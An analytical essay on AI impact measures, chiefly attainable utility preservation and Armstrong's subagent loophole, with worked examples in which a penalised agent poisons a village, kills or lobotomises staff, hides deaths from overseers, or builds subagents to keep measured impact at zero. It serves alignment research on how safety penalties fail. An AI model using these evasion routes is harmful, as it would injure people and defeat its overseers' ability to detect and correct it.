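Suppose the agent can make the drug by a clean process or by a quicker one that poisons the river and kills the villagers. The clean process earns a task reward of 0.80 and the dirty one 0.81. Both leave the agent with slightly better equipment, a mean change of 0.015, so the dirty process scores 0.01 more at every value of λ. Raising λ rules out the clean process at about 53, before it rules out the dirty one at 54.

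Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure with a physical measure. An AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, so it prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight only lets the designers choose between an idle plant and one that may release poison.

The reply about power also fails when a death completes the task. The agent that must rid a patient of cancer can do so by killing her. If she is unconscious, her death doesn't change how many labels the agent could print, and its reason to kill her is to complete the task, not to gain power.

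The staff may still protect people who cannot protect themselves. If they would switch the agent off after learning about the village, the dirty process puts all the agent's attainable values at risk. Turner relied on this effect when a reader of his 2018 work worried that an agent might cause extreme suffering. He expected the penalty to discourage anything that made people much more likely to turn the agent off, unless the agent was extremely sure it could keep the act secret.

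How sure the agent needs to be that it won't be discovered depends on the numbers. If discovery would reduce both attainable values to zero and λ is 1, the agent chooses the dirty process when the chance of discovery is below about 11 per cent. Raising λ can't bring that threshold below about 8 per cent. A small risk of being switched off cancels out the small gain from better equipment, so the dirty process gets a lower penalty than the clean one. The agent also has a reason to hide the deaths. The reader suggested that it might force its victims to keep quiet.

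Turner conceded that AUP does nothing for minds that an agent might simulate while reasoning. If such minds can suffer, they have even less influence than the villagers. He regarded this as a separate problem, partly because the formal theory treats an agent's reasoning as having no effect on the world.

### Which utilities would notice a lobotomy

A lobotomy leaves the victim's body, the building and nearly all physical resources in place. AUP can still register it if the victim was an obstacle, which is why lobotomising the staff produced a mean change of 0.375. In this respect AUP improves on banning the surgery, because sedating or isolating the staff would incur the same penalty if it reduced interference with the agent equally.

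However, the penalty depends on a person's net effect on the agent. Suppose a technician keeps the printer filled, which adds 0.15 to the attainable value of printing labels, but sometimes switches the machine off, which takes 0.15 away. Lobotomising her removes both effects, so the value doesn't change. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because the two effects cancel within a single goal.

If a person neither helps nor hinders the agent, whether the measure registers an attack on them depends on what the auxiliary utilities reward. The table shows how such an attack would change the attainable value of five utilities.

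| What the utility rewards | If the agent kills her | If the agent lobotomises her |
|---|---|---|
| Printing blue labels | No change | No change |
| Keeping her body warm | Falls | No change |
| Keeping her alive but passive | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Getting her to solve an unfamiliar puzzle | Falls | Falls |
| A random score for each state | Falls if the best states need her alive | Falls if the best states need her alert |

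Lobotomising a person hardly changes the utility for keeping her passive, because an agent that waits could still lobotomise her on the next turn. It does remove the agent's option of dealing with an alert person, and AUP registers lost options. The random scores can reflect that loss only if the agent's list of states has separate entries for alert and passive people.

The puzzle utility works best, but a designer would think of it only if they already had this harm in mind. It is easier to write than a definition of lobotomising, because the designer doesn't have to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation. They still have to specify how to identify a person and what counts as solving a puzzle.

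Adding more goals like label printing won't help, because they all measure the agent's freedom to act and so miss the same harms. Designers could instead add many arbitrary utilities and hope that some of them register these harms. If one in 1,000 depends on whether bystanders can think, designers need about 3,000 utilities for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

That one utility would then have little weight in the average. Suppose the dirty process, instead of poisoning the river, gives off fumes that leave passers-by unable to plan their lives. The attainable value of the one sensitive utility falls by 0.5, which adds about 0.00017 to the mean change. If everything else stays the same, the agent prefers the clean process to the dirty one only when λ exceeds 60. But once λ passes about 53, it prefers waiting to either process, so it never chooses the clean one.

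Penalising the largest change instead of the average would make the fumes count fully. But among 3,000 arbitrary utilities, some will probably reward leaving the test tubes unused, so the clean process would also get a large penalty. To distinguish the clean process from the one that produces fumes, designers need to give more weight to the utilities that concern people. Lindner and colleagues point out that AUP lets designers do this by choosing value functions that reflect what they care about. They add that designers can make the same mistakes in writing such functions for every possible state as they can in writing a reward.

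### Power held by a subagent

AUP measures what the penalised agent itself could do. If the agent builds a second machine, that machine's abilities count only as far as the first agent could use them. Stuart Armstrong's series of posts *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent could exploit this, and his *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through the examples.

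In his grid world, the agent earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward comes the first time any robot stands on a red button. The agent starts eight moves from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, and a long corridor stays well away from it. In one version, the penalty applies when the agent becomes better able to reach the red button than if it had never moved.

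Suppose each move of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. The attainable value of the auxiliary reward is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start and 0.90 on the square beside the red button. Taking the short corridor would incur a penalty for a gain of up to 0.47, so the agent takes the long one. But it can also build a subagent from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. When the subagent is beside the red button, the original agent is still eight moves away, so its attainable value is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

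The trick works only if the agent gives up some control. If the agent could order the subagent to press the red button, its attainable value would rise, so it has to fix the subagent's route in advance. That route also can't lead to the red button, because the original agent could then collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker rule. The original agent must not gain the power to press the button, but the subagent only has to avoid pressing it.

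AUP usually restarts its comparison at every step, which gives the subagent even more freedom because the original agent incurs no penalty while it does nothing. In Armstrong's example, the agent builds a subagent that stays still for two turns and then acts freely. The agent could still go straight to the red button during those two turns, so switching on the subagent doesn't change the agent's attainable value. The agent does nothing from then on. In the laboratory, a subagent could start killing or lobotomising the staff on its third turn, and the original agent's penalty would stay at zero.

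An agent doesn't need a subagent to avoid a penalty on its future options. Armstrong's general point is that it can do so by restricting those options. In the laboratory, killing the staff raised the attainable value of printing labels from 0.30 to 0.80. Suppose the agent first fits the printer with a permanent device that jams it once the output reaches 0.30, and limits the robot arm in a similar way at 0.40. Killing the staff then no longer increases what the agent could achieve on either goal. The penalty is zero, so killing scores 1 and the agent prefers it to the trial.

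The obvious repair is to count the subagent's power as well, but then the designers have to identify subagents in the world-model, just as they had to identify harms. Armstrong imagines that the agent rolls a boulder past the red button instead of sending a robot. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. But a robot with a fixed route cannot turn either, so it is unclear why the robot should count as having power if the boulder does not.

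Changing the comparison helps in some cases. Designers can predict what would happen if the agent followed some test policy for several turns after each action. A subagent can evade this by behaving well for as long as the original agent follows the test policy, and acting freely once the agent departs from it. But if the test policy is to do nothing and the agent really does nothing, the subagent can't tell the test from reality and never becomes completely free. Armstrong says predicting the agent's actual policy has the same effect. Both repairs leave open the loophole in which the subagent takes the short corridor.

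A penalty that counts only losses is more robust in one respect, because it penalises the agent for giving its only set of legs to an independent subagent and losing its own ability to reach the red button. But the agent can still avoid the penalty by giving the legs to an obedient subagent, or by building an independent one if it loses nothing by doing so. If both gains and losses are penalised, the agent has to meet both sets of conditions to avoid the penalty. Armstrong found a way to meet both in his grid and expects that a more intelligent agent could do so elsewhere.

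Turner had proposed a different safeguard, called intent verification, in 2018. It penalises steps that an agent pursuing only its task would consider a waste of effort, such as making a subagent hold back. A reader replied that the subagent could be made slightly useful, so that building it was still better for the task than doing nothing. Turner thought that some version of intent verification could deal with this, but he left open whether an agent's plans can always be divided into small enough steps and how to check larger steps.

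Armstrong's examples show that measured impact can be zero despite almost any amount of harm. He built them by hand, so they leave open whether a trained agent would discover these strategies. Tying the measure to a hypothetical rival or to the people who might be harmed avoids this particular loophole.

### Value-neutral, safe and useful

One critic of Turner's 2018 proposal doubted that any measure could be value-neutral, safe and useful at the same time, and problems like these fit that view. The critic admitted that this was unproven, but wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument did not apply to it.

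A penalty can easily make an agent safe by making it useless. Suppose the task utility can't exceed 1, the null action always earns 0, and every other action incurs a penalty of 2. Any plan that includes another action then scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent always does nothing. This penalty doesn't refer to human values and never permits a disaster. The critic pointed out that it met almost all the requirements on a list Turner had published, but not the requirement that a good measure be a natural concept.

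The critic therefore proposed that a measure should also rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, while still letting AI do most of what people used it for in 2018. Even this seemed too much to ask of a value-neutral measure. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at the game, even though its physical effects would have been the same.

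Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win at Go and leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that human goals aren't usually like "never lose once". He had not seen an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and asked for one. He thought the evidence so far suggested that objective impact was enough.

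The deaths in the village are such an example if "objective impact" means the number that AUP calculates, although they fall well short of extinction. Turner's position is stronger at the scale of extinction. People collectively supply an agent's electricity, repair it and can stop it, so killing or lobotomising everyone would change what almost any agent could achieve.

Mass infertility is a harder case for Turner. It would have little effect on the agent for decades, and if the value of rewards falls by 1 per cent a month, a change 60 years away counts for less than a thousandth of its full size. But people would notice the missing births much sooner, so the measured impact would stay low only if they couldn't trace the cause or had no way to respond. Armstrong's subagents are a more general answer to Turner's challenge, because they allow even the destruction of humanity to go unmeasured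 under the step-by-step comparison. Turner could reply that this is a flaw in one formula.

Turner also said in AUP's defence that it has a moderate awareness of human values, because people switch off agents whose behaviour they dislike. As the critic replied, the more AUP depends on this, the less value-neutral it is. In the river example, whether the agent poisons the village depends on whether the staff would find out and care.

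Paul Christiano gave a different answer to Turner's challenge. He thought the most likely bad outcome was gradual: AI makes the world change faster, and people come to rely on it until they can no longer choose where they are going. He couldn't see how this would involve more objective impact than the help people had wanted from AI. Turner responded that a good measure would limit how far each agent could push the world and keep the combined effect of many agents within the sum of their limits, though he didn't claim that AUP already did this.

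### Measuring people's own power

Newer work measures what people can do instead of what the agent can do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that aims to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the theory further and notes that AUP takes the agent's perspective. The proposed agent doesn't need to know what anyone wants. It treats a goal as any set of states a person might want to bring about, and calculates how likely the person would be to succeed.

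With the parameter that they favour, one person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum runs over all possible goals g, and C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person reaches g, given how the agent's model predicts they would act if they wanted it. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Power is measured in bits, so a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1.

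Suppose a technician can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, and ignore the discount. Each C(g) is 1, so her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a lobotomy leaves her doing the same thing whatever she wants, one C(g) is 1 and the rest are 0, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If it leaves her acting at random, with each outcome equally likely, each C(g) is 1/8. Their squares add up to 1/8, so her power is log₂ (1/8) = −3 bits.

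The formula therefore registers the lobotomy without needing a definition of it, and would do so even if the victim had no influence on the agent. It also registers the villagers' deaths, because dying would end their ability to reach any goal. Using a subagent would not help the agent hide the harm, provided the agent's model predicted what the subagent would do to people.

In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it had never received a reward for the person's actual goal. The result shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but it provides little evidence about lobotomising, since the robot could not damage the person's judgement.

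The method needs much more information than AUP does. Designers must supply the set of people, their possible goals and a model of how they behave, including their habits, mistakes and expectations of each other. If the model assumes that the technician will keep choosing sensibly after the operation, her measured power won't fall. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which would lead the agent into wishful thinking. They also predict that the agent would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made them better at reaching their goals.

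To combine the power of different people, the 2026 paper uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. When ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, no gain for one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. Gains for a larger number of people can. Lobotomising the technician adds 0.875 to the sum, and a drug that raises a patient from one bit to two subtracts 0.25, so curing four patients outweighs the lobotomy. Ruling out any such trade between one person's last bit and gains for eight billion others who start with one bit each would require ξ to be about 33.

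The formula also depends on which people it counts. If two people have one bit each, P is 0. If the agent kills one of them and the dead person stays in the sum with a power of zero, P falls to about −0.58. If the program instead removes the dead from the sum, P rises to 1, so the agent has increased its measure of human power by killing someone. A birth adds a term to the sum and lowers P, which would give the agent a reason to make people infertile. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed set of people, so neither problem arises in their examples. They acknowledge that in very large contexts designers would face questions about population ethics and who counts as human.
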